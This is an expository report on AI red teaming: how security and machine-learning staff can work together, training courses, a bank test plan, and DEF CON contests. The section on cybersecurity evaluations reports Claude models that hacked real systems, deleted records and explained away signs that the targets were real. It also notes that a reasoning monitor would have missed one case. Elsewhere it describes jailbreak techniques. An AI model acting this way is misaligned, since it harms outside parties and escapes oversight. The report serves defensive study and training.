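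Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, reports that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act or read sensitive information. This is a strong reason to have security staff on the team. Fabian also finds that attacking a model is more like social engineering (manipulating people) than exploiting a bug, and that many attacks don't require advanced mathematics. Security testers may therefore be more useful on AI systems than they expect.

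NVIDIA's arrangement probably helps people learn from each other faster, while Google's lets each group keep its own specialists and methods. Each company reported on its own arrangement, and neither compared it with any other. A company with three or four models needs neither arrangement and can instead borrow a security tester and an engineer for two weeks.

### What gets in the way inside organisations

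For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did or managed red teaming of generative AI. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The participants included company staff, outside contractors and university researchers. Most were in their twenties, and more than half had under a year of experience.

Eleven participants said that red teaming began after developers had built the software, and four said that it sometimes came just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. On the fifth day of testing, one contractor's boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another participant's team found that it could interrupt the sensors used by a weather prediction system. The team's managers were furious and ordered it to stop.

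Red teams also had little power. In one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Another red team had only four members, all part-time interns. Most companies gave no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at disturbing output. At one company, managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography to women.

A mixed team may test less creatively. A university researcher told Ren and colleagues that red teamers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible. As a simple precaution, the testers can write down their first ideas for attacks before the developers explain the defences.

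These interviews can't show how common such pressure is, in China or elsewhere. But they suggest that adding skilled people to a red team won't help much if the manager responsible for the launch can overrule them.

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, studied a different group of 22 people, who create or reuse the collections of prompts that testers send to language models. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through a huge number of possible prompts, and cared about how many attacks succeeded and how varied they were. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, and measured how well their results matched labels people had agreed on beforehand.

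These views lead to different reports. Suppose one tester sends a chatbot 1,000 rewordings of a single trick and 300 succeed. Another sends 100 quite different prompts and five succeed, for three unrelated reasons. The first tester has a much higher success rate, 30% against 5%, but has found only one weakness, while the second has found three. A mixed team should report the number of distinct weaknesses as well as the success rate.

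Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single prompts, although a real user can keep a conversation going for an hour. A company that tests its chatbot with one of these collections should add longer conversations of its own. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues left out datasets about security exploits when they recruited participants, so their study provides little evidence about people who attack whole systems.

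### Tests that reached real companies

Red teams increasingly use AI agents as testers, and Google is putting a lot of effort into this. An agent can work for many hours without a person watching, so a mistake in the test environment can do much more damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases. In each, Anthropic was measuring how well a Claude model could hack by asking it to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

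All four prompts told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None specified which systems were in scope or where the model could search.

| Model | What it did | What happened when signs appeared that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository; 15 real systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database | Its written reasoning kept calling the internet a simulation, and it continued |
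| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | It recognised that the company was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, and continued |
| An internal research model | Broke into the systems of an unrelated company | It stopped once it concluded that they were real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in the same depth |

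Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. All four tests came from the same outside partner. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reported that neither had known about the misconfiguration.

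In that first account, from July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. In a recreation of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%.

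Either team working alone on these incidents might have left a serious problem in place. The security team might have fixed only the network, and the engineers might have retrained the model but left the connection open. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues could still write that misaligned AI systems (those that act against their developers' intentions) seemed to pose very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. They also compared such systems to insider threats, and that comparison now looks like the better guide to handling an AI tester.

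The incidents also show that monitoring needs both groups. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact. It would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. A record of network traffic doesn't depend on the model's reasoning or statements. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

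Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company now asks outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor each run live. They should also confirm that the task is possible, because an agent that can't reach its target will often look for another way to finish. Limits in the prompt should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment that may be false.

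### A joint engagement in six steps

The hypothetical bank is about to release an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their balances and starts payments. The security team and the engineers plan one test of the whole system.

1. Scope. The manager who decides on risks, an engineer and a security tester write down what they want to find out. They choose two security questions: can one customer see another's balance, and can anyone make the assistant start a payment that the account holder didn't ask for? They add a content question, whether it gives advice that the bank may not legally give, and invite someone from compliance to judge the answers. They also record which version they are testing and which guardrails it has, and decide what result would delay the release. Feffer and colleagues have published a list of questions for planning a test that covers most of this.

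2. Written rules. The rules name every system in scope and put everything else out of bounds, including the systems of the company that supplies the model. The bank promises not to take legal action against testers who stay within the rules, and both sides agree on who may publish what, and when. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe other rules that the bank can copy. Google's testers attack only systems that its parent company fully owns and manages, never touch real customer data, and set up synthetic accounts as targets. The rules should also list the reasons for stopping early, such as contact with real data. An embarrassing result isn't one of them.

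3. Roles. A security tester and an engineer who didn't build the assistant carry out the attacks. The developers answer their questions but don't choose what they try. An analyst watches the logs and can stop the test at any time. Disputes go to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. If the testers will see disturbing material, the bank arranges breaks and counselling before they start.

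4. Testing. The analyst first tries to reach the internet and the live payment system from the test environment, and nobody starts until both attempts fail. The engineer checks that the assistant works normally there. The testers then try the easy attacks first, as real attackers would, and combine their skills. For example, the security tester finds out who could alter the documents that the assistant reads, and the engineer finds out whether an altered document changes what it does. They log every attempt, including failures. At Google, such a log protects the testers, helps the blue team tell the exercise from a real attack, and later shows what the blue team missed. If the testers use an AI agent, its prompt contains the same limits as the written rules, and the analyst monitors its network traffic as well as its reasoning.

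5. Report. The testers write one report for both groups, with each attack told in order and the details from the reporting form in the previous section. It includes what the analyst noticed and what nobody had time to test. Sinha and colleagues divide the remaining work sensibly: the testers demonstrate each weakness and argue fairly for how much it matters, and the system's owner works with them on a fix. Each fix gets an owner and a date.

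6. Retest. The testers repeat the successful attacks after the fix, and they need enough attempts to rule out luck. Suppose an attack worked 5% of the time before the fix. Ten failures in a row prove very little, since they would happen about 60% of the time even if the fix had done nothing (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). For an attack with success rate *p*, the number of attempts *n* should satisfy

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05$$

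With *p* = 0.05, this takes 59 failed attempts, each in a fresh conversation. The testers should then try new versions of the attack, since a fix may block only the exact wording they reported. The engineers check that the assistant still answers ordinary questions, because one that refuses everything would also pass the retest.

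## Training each group in the other's subject

The bank's joint test needs a security tester who can tell a weakness in a model from its ordinary errors, and an engineer who thinks about who could gain access to the model. Few people can do both, so companies send staff on courses. The two groups need to learn different things, so a course that suits one will often bore or confuse the other.

### What engineers should learn first

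University teaching on attacks tends to start with algorithms. The University of Idaho's *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), the first lecture of a computer science course, covers several ways to calculate a small change that fools an image classifier, then defences against such changes, then poisoning and privacy attacks. That order suits future researchers, but most working engineers have a more basic problem. The people Mink and colleagues interviewed had little usable learning material, and their worst mistakes were about who could carry out an attack.

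A first lesson for machine-learning engineers should cover access, including what a customer with an ordinary account can do to a model and who could have changed the training data before it arrived. They should then learn whom to call when something looks wrong and what to keep as evidence. They can learn the mathematics when they have to choose a defence, and they will probably find it easier than security analysts would.

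The invented spam filter makes a good exercise. Each engineer plays the spammer, using an ordinary account, and has to get "winner, prize, free" through without seeing the weights. Adding three words worth −2 each lowers the total to zero, which is low enough to pass. If one word in 50 has that weight, finding three takes about 150 test messages on average, which a short script can send in seconds. The engineers then look at the mail provider's log and decide what in it would have revealed the attack. The exercise takes about an hour and shows them that an attacker doesn't need to get into the back end.

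### A survey of 12 professionals

The evidence in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is too weak to support its conclusion that a background in security makes people more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning does not. If true, that conclusion would be a strong argument for teaching security to engineers.

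The researchers surveyed 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a message board for alumni of their university. Each received $5 for ten minutes. Five had come across a security problem in a machine-learning project. Seven tried to keep up with new threats, mostly through social media, and about two-thirds expected security measures to affect a model's accuracy. When asked how companies could protect their models, respondents commonly suggested training the engineers.

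To compare backgrounds, Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for very small samples. It gives the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least as unlikely as the observed one, and researchers usually want this to be below 0.05. Seven of the 12 people had studied security, and there are 792 ways to choose seven people from 12. In 28 of them the answers would fall exactly as they did in the survey. In another 29 they would form an even less likely pattern. So

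$$p=\frac{28+29}{792}\approx 0.07$$

The paper left out the 29 and reported 28 ÷ 792 = 0.035, which looks significant. It made the same mistake in its other comparisons, and some of its printed figures also contain arithmetic errors. The right-hand column below gives the full test, calculated from the paper's tables.

| Background | Figure in the paper | Full test |
|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | 0.80 |
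| Security education | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | 0.73 |
| Machine-learning experience | 0.101 | 1.00 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | 0.07 |

None of the six results is significant, and the figures for security education and machine-learning education are almost identical. The results would have needed caution even if the calculations had been correct, because six independent tests at the 0.05 level have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁶). These six tests aren't independent, since they use the same 12 people and the same answer, but the problem is similar.

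The answers also point in the opposite direction from the paper's conclusion, although with only 12 people this too could easily be chance. The paper measured "concern" by how relevant people thought security was to machine learning. Only one of the seven people who had studied security chose "extremely relevant", compared with three of the five who had not. Three of the four who had studied machine learning chose it, compared with one of the eight who had not. However, the paper numbers the question about machine-learning education inconsistently, so that table may belong to a different question.

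In Boenisch and colleagues' larger survey, which is better evidence, more experienced engineers knew somewhat more about attacks. A company has no good reason to assume that its engineers don't care about security.

### Two bakery puzzles for students

Kakkad and colleagues also built two capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, hacking puzzles that reveal a secret text, called a flag, to players who solve them. None of the 12 professionals had mentioned such puzzles as a way to learn about attacks on models. The researchers tested theirs on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University, recruited with posters asking for "security or CTF enthusiasts". Ten of the students specialised in information security and only two in artificial intelligence, so the study mostly tested teaching machine learning to security people.

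In the first puzzle, players type sentences about bakery products into a model that retrains after each one. They win when the model is at least 80% confident on all six test sentences. Twelve of the 15 players solved it within the 15-minute limit.

In the second puzzle, players attack a bakery's chatbot that learns from customers' messages. They have to poison it until it mistakes the best-selling cookie for another product. They know how the system works and can see its training data. One intended method is feature collision, in which the attacker writes a training example that looks harmless and has the right label, but the model treats it as nearly the same as the target. None of the 15 players solved the puzzle, although eight thought 15 minutes was long enough.

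The students who succeeded had therefore improved a model without attacking one. The first puzzle is still useful because it shows that a model that learns from anyone's input will also learn from an attacker's. But moving from that lesson to feature collision is too big a step for fifteen minutes. The researchers propose adding hints for beginners and an intermediate level with simpler poisoning, such as changing labels. They also plan more realistic scenarios, since some students could not relate to the bakery.

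The students rated four statements before and after the puzzles. Afterwards, more of them disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more thought such puzzles were a good way to learn about subjects like machine learning. They were slightly less enthusiastic about puzzles for learning security. The people who designed the exercise measured these changes in opinion minutes after it ended, with no comparison group. The results don't show whether anyone could recognise a poisoning attack a month later. The paper also reports that students' liking for puzzles depended on what they had studied, with a figure of 0.006, but the full test again gives about 0.07.

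The puzzles may be more useful as a cheap supplement than the results suggest. Nine of the 15 students had learned about cryptography from earlier capture-the-flag challenges, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning that way. People who already enjoy these puzzles would probably try some about machine learning if more existed.

### What security staff should learn first

Analysts usually understand access better than engineers do, but many have never trained a model. They should follow Gallatin's advice to train one and test it on held-out examples before they study attacks. Otherwise they can't tell whether 15 successes in 50 attempts is a weakness or normal behaviour. They should also see how adding a defence affects accuracy, because engineers will object if accuracy drops.

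Some courses start with this. Wild West Hackin' Fest's *Mile High 2026 Pre-Con* (2026) offered one for security staff on the history, concepts and data science behind AI. The best-documented example is the two-day training that NVIDIA's AI red team gave at Black Hat USA, a large security conference, in 2023. It consisted of more than 20 notebooks and 200 slides, in eight modules:

1. an introduction, which began with NumPy, a Python library for handling arrays of numbers;
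2. evasion;
3. extraction (here, copying a model);
4. assessments, or how to test a system methodically;
5. inversion (recovering training data);
6. membership inference;
7. poisoning;
8. all of these applied to large language models.

Each module covered some theory and then a practical scenario. NVIDIA admits that "it was a lot". Even eight hours of teaching a day would allow less than 50 minutes for each of the 20 notebooks, lectures included. Attendees took the material home to finish at their own pace, and they left with a basic method for assessing systems at work.

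Attendees mainly asked two kinds of question. Some were about reshaping, which means rearranging an array into the layout a model expects. Engineers do this routinely, but beginners often get stuck on it, so a course for analysts should have someone in the room who can fix the problem quickly. Many other questions were about how likely attacks on models are and how much harm they do. NVIDIA points out that security products have used machine learning for years and that people get past them every day. That is true of malware detectors, but it is little evidence of how often anyone attacks a bank's credit model. To find that out, an analyst has to look at the bank's own logs with someone who understands the model.

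NVIDIA (2024) repeated the training a year later with Dreadnode, an AI security company. Participants ranged from data scientists and security engineers to heads of security. The introduction now used PyTorch, so the analysts learned on a library that many engineers use at work. A self-guided version, *Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning*, disrupts a company less than a conference trip, but an analyst who gets stuck on an array has nobody to ask. Two or three people could take it together, with an engineer available for an hour a week.

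### Shorter courses, mostly about language models

The security company SpecterOps announced a set of courses in July 2026, with one on language models to follow (Chiles, 2026, *Introducing the SpecterOps Tradecraft Academy*). It released that course in October in partnership with OpenAI. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes eight hours of material in three parts, which cover building and assessing language models and agents, attacks such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, and using AI for security work such as reverse engineering. Participants have 30 days to use the material and a separate 30 days with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

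The last part will be useful to many analysts, but it teaches them to work with a model rather than protect one. A manager who wants staff to assess the company's own systems should check how much of a course covers protecting models. The manager should also check which types of model it covers, since eight hours on language models won't prepare anyone to examine a fraud detector.

Courses for security staff from other providers include *SEC411* from the training company SANS; *Applied AI Security for Higher Ed Professionals* (2026) from EDUCAUSE, the association of university technology staff; and *AI Security Fundamentals for the Cyber Workforce Course (Self-Paced)* from Graduate School USA.

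| Course | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA at Black Hat | Two days | Attacks on many kinds of model |
| SpecterOps and OpenAI | 8 hours | Building, attacking and using language models and agents |
| SANS SEC411 | Three days, or 24 hours alone | Defending language models, with five labs |
| EDUCAUSE | Four sessions of 90 minutes | Attacks on language models in a simulated university network |
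| Graduate School USA | 6 hours, $899 | How attackers target AI and how to defend it, using ATLAS, OWASP's list and NIST's risk framework |

The four short sessions are probably the easiest format to copy for staff who have to keep doing their normal jobs. People can try something at work between sessions and come back with questions.

### Certificates and the NICE framework

Some professional certificates for security staff now cover AI. SANS's *SEC535*, a three-day course with 14 labs, leads to one called GIAC Offensive AI Analyst. The course teaches attacks that use AI tools, which the certificate's title doesn't make clear. A certificate holder may therefore know how criminals use a language model to break into a network but not how to test the company's own model for poisoning. An employer hiring someone to do that testing should ask candidates to describe such a test.

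Employers seem to want both skills. In *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance*, Geller (2026) lists red teaming alongside coordinating security operations centres, where analysts use AI as a tool.

NIST maintains the NICE framework, a US catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills in cybersecurity jobs. The framework is more useful for planning training than for hiring. Its AI Security area describes the ability to understand AI systems and use them securely. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) filled in this area with 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements, and 38 of the 90 were newly written.

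NIST intends the area to be broad and basic, and says particular jobs may need their own additions. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) added a job in supply-chain risk management in April. A company would do better to pick the ten or so statements that its own models require, and mark which staff already meet them, than to try to teach all 90. EDUCAUSE's *AI Security for Higher Ed* (2026), a one-day workshop, taught something similar by having participants attack language models and then match what they had done to the framework. The framework has more than three knowledge statements for each skill statement, which makes it tempting to teach by lecture and test with a quiz, but that wouldn't show whether people can do the work.

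### New university programmes

American universities are quickly adding courses on AI security. Geller's *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (2026) reports new undergraduate and graduate classes and professional certificates across the country, and surging student interest. Geller links this partly to the incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. A month later, Geller's *Cybersecurity education in the AI era* (2026) described AI security as a popular new university discipline, though courses in it were still less common than ordinary cybersecurity courses or AI courses that don't cover security.

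Government scholarships also give universities a reason to update their security courses. The CyberCorps scholarships, which pay students' tuition in exchange for government service, now include training in AI, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Adapting CyberCorps SFS to AI Threats Is Key for the Future* (2026). The think tank also wants shared teaching material for small departments, which may have nobody able to teach both subjects.

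On the machine-learning side, University of Chicago News' *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026) announced a nine-month degree for people who already have a technical background. Students take nine courses, and one of the four compulsory ones covers AI security, safety and governance. The first students start in autumn 2027 and won't reach employers before mid-2028, so until then companies have to train the people they already have.

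### Does any of this training work?

The providers are confident in their courses. NVIDIA wrote that its 2024 participants left with "a grounded knowledge of ML and attacks against ML systems". Chiles, who runs the SpecterOps courses, told Lagonsin that the company built its course to close the gap between using AI and understanding it. Both statements may be true, but neither is backed by a test of what participants knew before and after. Instructors' accounts of their own courses are useful for deciding what to teach, but they are poor evidence that participants learned the material.

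Okpala, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2024) taught machine learning to sociology students at North Carolina A&T State University through a practical lab, described in *AI-Cybersecurity Education Through Designing AI-based Cyberharassment Detection Lab*. Students trained a model to detect online bullying and tried it on their own sentences. They rated their own knowledge before and after the lab, on a scale from 1 (proficient) to 5 (none).

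| How well students understood machine learning | Before | After | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | 4.10 (21 students) | 3.89 (9 students) | No |
| Autumn 2022 | 4.43 (21 students) | 3.13 (16 students) | Yes |

In spring the lab showed students the raw code. Most had hardly programmed before, and they found the code frustrating. They also complained about the terminology and about instructions that assumed too much. For the autumn, Okpala and colleagues hid the code, simplified the language and broke the instructions into smaller steps. They also recommend a lecture before the lab, which students found particularly helpful.

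The autumn result is encouraging but easy to overrate. Twelve of the 21 spring students and five autumn students didn't answer the second survey, and those who did may have been the ones who had got on well. With only nine answers, the spring survey could also have missed a modest improvement. Several things changed at once, so nobody can tell which helped. The students also rated themselves, and self-ratings were unreliable in Bieringer and colleagues' interviews.

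The students were also very different from security analysts, and the lab didn't cover attacks on models. Many analysts can read a short program, and hiding the code would remove something they need to see. It probably still holds that a first attempt at teaching an unfamiliar subject can fail for ordinary reasons, such as jargon, and that teachers can find this out by asking, as they did here. A company should expect to rewrite its course after the first group takes it.

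In ordinary software security, the threat-modelling game that Tøndel and colleagues studied taught people something but seemed to change little in what they built. If training on models follows the same pattern, people will score better on a quiz at the end of the course, but the models will be no safer. Geller reports that security training for general staff works better when it covers the company's own risks than when it is generic. That training deals with topics like phishing emails, but the finding is still a sensible reason to use the company's own models in exercises.

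### A plan for ten engineers and ten security staff

The plan below takes nine hours per person, or 180 working hours for all 20 participants. It uses EDUCAUSE's format of 90-minute sessions, twice a week for three weeks. The two groups take the first four sessions separately and the last two together. Two more people, an engineer and an analyst, teach the sessions, and both should first finish a course such as NVIDIA's self-guided one.

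The organiser first picks half of each group at random, five engineers and five security staff, to take the course. The others take it after the check three months later. This keeps half the staff at their normal work and provides a comparison group, which none of the courses above seems to have had.

| Session | Engineers | Security staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get spam past a filter with an ordinary account, then find the attack in the log | Train the same filter and measure its accuracy on held-out messages |
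| 2 | List everyone who could change the training data of a model they work on | Change some training labels, retrain, and see whether the accuracy test reveals it |
| 3 | Read a query log with a copying attempt hidden in it, and say what they would ask the account holder | Add a defence, then measure how many attacks it stops and how many good inputs it now refuses |
| 4 | Handle an invented incident: what to keep, whom to call, when to switch the model off | Try prompt injection on a test copy of the company's assistant, 50 times per prompt, and report the success rate |
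| 5, together | In pairs, one from each group, attack a test copy of a company model | The same |
| 6, together | In the same pairs, fix one weakness, repeat the attack and write a one-page report | The same |

The second session for security staff fills the gap that Kakkad and colleagues left between their two puzzles. If the company has no suitable model for session 5, the pairs can use MintNV, an exercise from NVIDIA's *Learning to Defend AI Deployments Using an Exploit Simulation Environment*. Players must get past a defence that uses machine learning to take over a computer. NVIDIA designed the exercise to bring researchers and security professionals together, and neither partner is likely to find it easy alone. Public contests can provide further practice.

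After session 2, the teachers should ask everyone to write down one thing they didn't understand. If several people name the same thing, session 3 should start with it.

#### The check after three months

The organiser gives each of the 20 people a small, realistic task to do alone, all on the same day, rather than a quiz, which would measure memory. At the start of the plan, the organiser tells everyone that such an exercise will come at some point, but not when or what it will be.

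- Each engineer reviews a one-page proposal to retrain a model every month on records that clients upload. An engineer passes by asking who could falsify the records and by bringing in the security team before approving it.
- Each member of the security staff gets an alert about a valid account that has sent 500 nearly identical queries to a model in an hour. They pass by asking to see the queries and contacting the model's engineer. Closing the alert because the account is valid is a fail.

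Someone who doesn't know who has taken the course marks the answers, using criteria written before the course began. Suppose eight of the ten trained people pass and two of the ten still waiting do. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the course probably helped. If seven and three pass instead, the p-value is 0.18, and the organiser should treat the result as a hint and combine it with those of later groups. A trial with twenty people is large enough to detect a large effect but will often miss a small one. Some people in the waiting group may also have learned the lessons from trained colleagues, which would make the course look less effective than it was.

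People may behave better in an exercise than when they are busy with normal work, so the organiser should also check tickets and release records from the same three months. These will show how often engineers contacted the security team before a launch and how often analysts asked an engineer about a model. The numbers will be small, and one big project could distort them, but they give evidence of everyday habits that the exercise can't provide.

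If the trained group does no better, the organiser should ask its members why before buying another course. An engineer may have known that the records were risky but had no time to say so, or an analyst may not have known whom to call about the model. More teaching won't help in either case. If people didn't recognise the problem, the teachers can rewrite the sessions and try again with the ten people who have been waiting.

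## Community events that bring the groups together

Few companies have anyone who can teach both security and machine learning, so many staff have to learn from outsiders. Volunteers run contests and talks to teach them, many at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas that draws about 30,000 people each August. DEF CON has "villages", where people interested in one subject, such as cars or medical devices, run their own programme. One of these, AI Village, aims to teach security people about the risks of AI and AI people about security. Sven Cattell, a mathematician who has also worked on malware detection, founded it in 2018.

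So far it has probably done more of the first. Most of its early members already built models that detect malware, spam or intruders. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Cattell writes that by 2022 a growing number of machine-learning people were learning security, but few people in security knew machine learning. An older contest that challenged players to get malware past detectors drew excellent entrants, but from a narrow group, because it required both machine learning and reverse engineering.

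### The 2022 contest with NVIDIA

In 2022, AI Village and NVIDIA's AI red team ran a month-long capture-the-flag contest around DEF CON. Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build models, hosted it and offered $25,000 in prizes. According to NVIDIA's *Improving Machine Learning Security Skills at a DEF CON Competition*, more than 3,000 people from over 70 countries worked on 22 challenges. Cattell wrote some easy ones to teach hackers NumPy. Experienced players finished these within an hour, but all the easy challenges together were worth fewer points than one hard challenge.

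In one task, on membership inference, players could send images to a classifier and see its answers. They had to find images it had trained on, which spelled out the flag. Some players changed pixels at random until they found the right images. Others guessed that the training data came from a standard public dataset and tried images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. In another task, John MacGillivray worked out which public model the target was built on and could then prepare an attack offline. Both shortcuts came from investigating the target first, as a security tester would.

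In the hardest challenge, players received a poisoned image-cropping model and had to recreate the poisoned training image. There were more than 800 billion possibilities, and nobody found the answer during the contest. The day after, the organisers hinted that the colours came from a common plotting library, which cut the number of possibilities to hundreds of thousands. A player who had been working with 16 million colours now needed only nine, and found the answer within hours.

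NVIDIA concluded that security professionals and machine-learning engineers both wanted to learn the subject and that the contest had brought them together. The turnout supports the first claim. For the second, NVIDIA gives no figures on how many entrants came from each profession or whether they worked together, although players discussed the unsolved challenge online for two weeks. Holding the contest on Kaggle was still a good idea because engineers already used the site.

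### 2023: can a crowd find what companies miss?

The first Generative Red Team grew out of a demonstration at DEF CON in 2022, where visitors tried out image generators. One typed "good nurses" and unintentionally got sexual images. Cattell thought that a crowd of hackers would find problems that a company's own testers had not imagined, and that the event would draw more security people into the field.

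After ChatGPT's release, people were publicly embarrassing AI companies with harmful outputs, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff saw AI Village as another attempt to do this. Cattell had cancelled the AI Village event by the end of January 2023. Austin Carson of SeedAI, a non-profit, revived it with a trial for 30 community college students, and support from the White House helped persuade the companies to take part.

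At DEF CON, each player had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, such as getting a model to state something false or reveal a hidden credit card number. The organisers hid which of eight models the player was using. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints results showing that 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations. Michigan Public (2023) reported that one player mentioned a private investigator looking for tips and got detailed instructions for secretly tracking someone with an Apple AirTag.

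The most successful tricks, such as asking for a story or claiming to be an authority, were hard to distinguish from ordinary use. An innocent user who mentions an opinion may therefore get a false answer that agrees with it. The data can't show which company's model was safest. The conversations didn't include company names, and some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others supplied whole systems with extra filters.

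The conference network also caused trouble on the first day. Cattell reports that when data was lost, people's registration codes were used up before they had accounts. Cattell adds that a fix by Scale AI, which supplied the platform, put passwords into web addresses, which were then logged. *DEF CON 31 AIV Post Mortem* (2024), by one of the platform's maintainers, attributes some of the sign-up failures to codes that several people had received, and says the password problem affected only a few users. Both report that staff erased the passwords from the logs. The maintainer counted only 390 server errors in 134,500 requests, but this excludes requests that never reached the server.

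AI Village later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the 2023 contest had not uncovered unknown flaws or shown how to improve the models. The contest did show that companies would let thousands of strangers attack their models in public, which had been in doubt six months earlier.

### 2024: hackers against a model card

The second event tested whether hackers could report flaws in a form that a developer could act on. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes it from the developer's side. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a second model, WildGuard, filtering harmful requests. The organisers wrote a model card with claims they knew were too ambitious, and paid hackers who showed that the card was wrong or incomplete. A panel that included the institute's own staff judged the reports in the room over two days.

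The 495 participants filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 from a pool of $10,000. *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, from DEF CON Franklin, a joint project of the conference and the University of Chicago, gives the total earned as $7,850, shared by 48 people.

The panel sent most reports back at the first check. Players typically submitted one prompt that had produced something harmful, as they would submit one working exploit for a website. But one harmful answer is no evidence against a card that gives a refusal rate of 90%, a rate that implies about ten answers per 100 requests. Thirty answers to 100 different requests would be evidence.

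In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Dustin Farley, who was used to reporting web vulnerabilities, describes going to the developers' table at the event to ask what a model card was and whether reports needed statistics. Staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute helped him use a notebook for the first time so that he could run prompts in bulk. He then showed that scattering random characters through a request cut the refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%, and the developers added this finding to the model card. Farley earned $2,350, including a prize for the best body of work.

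The prize for the best single report went to a policy researcher. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* explains that the researcher began with jailbreaks, then realised that the task was to attack the model card, not the model. The card did not rule out legal advice. When asked about a Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill" that does not exist, OLMo summarised it. After 20 such prompts, the developers changed the card to rule out professional advice.

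McGregor and colleagues expect this change to make similar harm much less likely among responsible users. That seems optimistic, since few users read model cards and the model could still give the advice. The institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document the players hadn't seen. The report therefore mainly exposed a gap between two documents, which is still useful to know.

The players' reports also led the panel to a fault in the system around the model. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the organisers' setup prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, rather than blocking the answer. This was more permissive than the panel expected and made jailbreaks easier. Nobody had told the players how the two models were connected, so they could find only the symptoms.

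Money affected what players reported. On the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic flaws. Players produced so many jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them that evening. McGregor and colleagues still recommend small awards with limits, because they think Farley would have given up without the awards.

Of these events, this one has the best evidence that the two groups taught each other something. Farley learned to measure a failure rate, and the developers learned how their own filter worked. This happened mostly in conversation. The organisers had put together four software tools within three months, and McGregor and colleagues believe the event would have failed if players and judges had not been able to talk in person.

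### 2025: testing the tests

The 2024 event showed that some of the evaluations that model cards rely on were faulty. An evaluation is a set of inputs with code that checks the outputs. If an evaluation of a spam filter contains no spam with added office words, for example, a 99% score gives false assurance. The third Generative Red Team was therefore to pay people for showing that evaluations were incomplete or wrong. AI Village also hoped to get findings that companies could use in bulk, because results from the first two events had come in awkward formats.

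The organisers announced the event for DEF CON in August 2025, but they also posted an undated notice on its page that it would run online in about a month. The idea was good, but AI Village does not seem to have published any results or attendance figures that would show whether it works, and its summary of the three events gives no outcome for this one.

### DEF CON 34 and other meeting places

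The AI Village programme for August 2026 was mostly about agents and had no Generative Red Team. It included 34 posters, six fireside chats and two competitions. In one competition, *HalCTF*, players built an agent that attacked practice targets without their help. Everyone used the same central model service, so nobody could win by owning better hardware. A security tester would learn a lot about building agents this way, but less about protecting a company's model. In the other competition, novices could learn how to give a model tools by having it play Pokémon.

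The posters may be more useful for bringing the two groups together, because visitors can question the author at length. AI Village's call for posters also invited negative results and repeats of earlier work, which conference talks rarely cover. One poster covered prompt injection hidden in the data that security monitoring tools collect, a problem for both the analysts who read the alerts and the engineers who build AI assistants.

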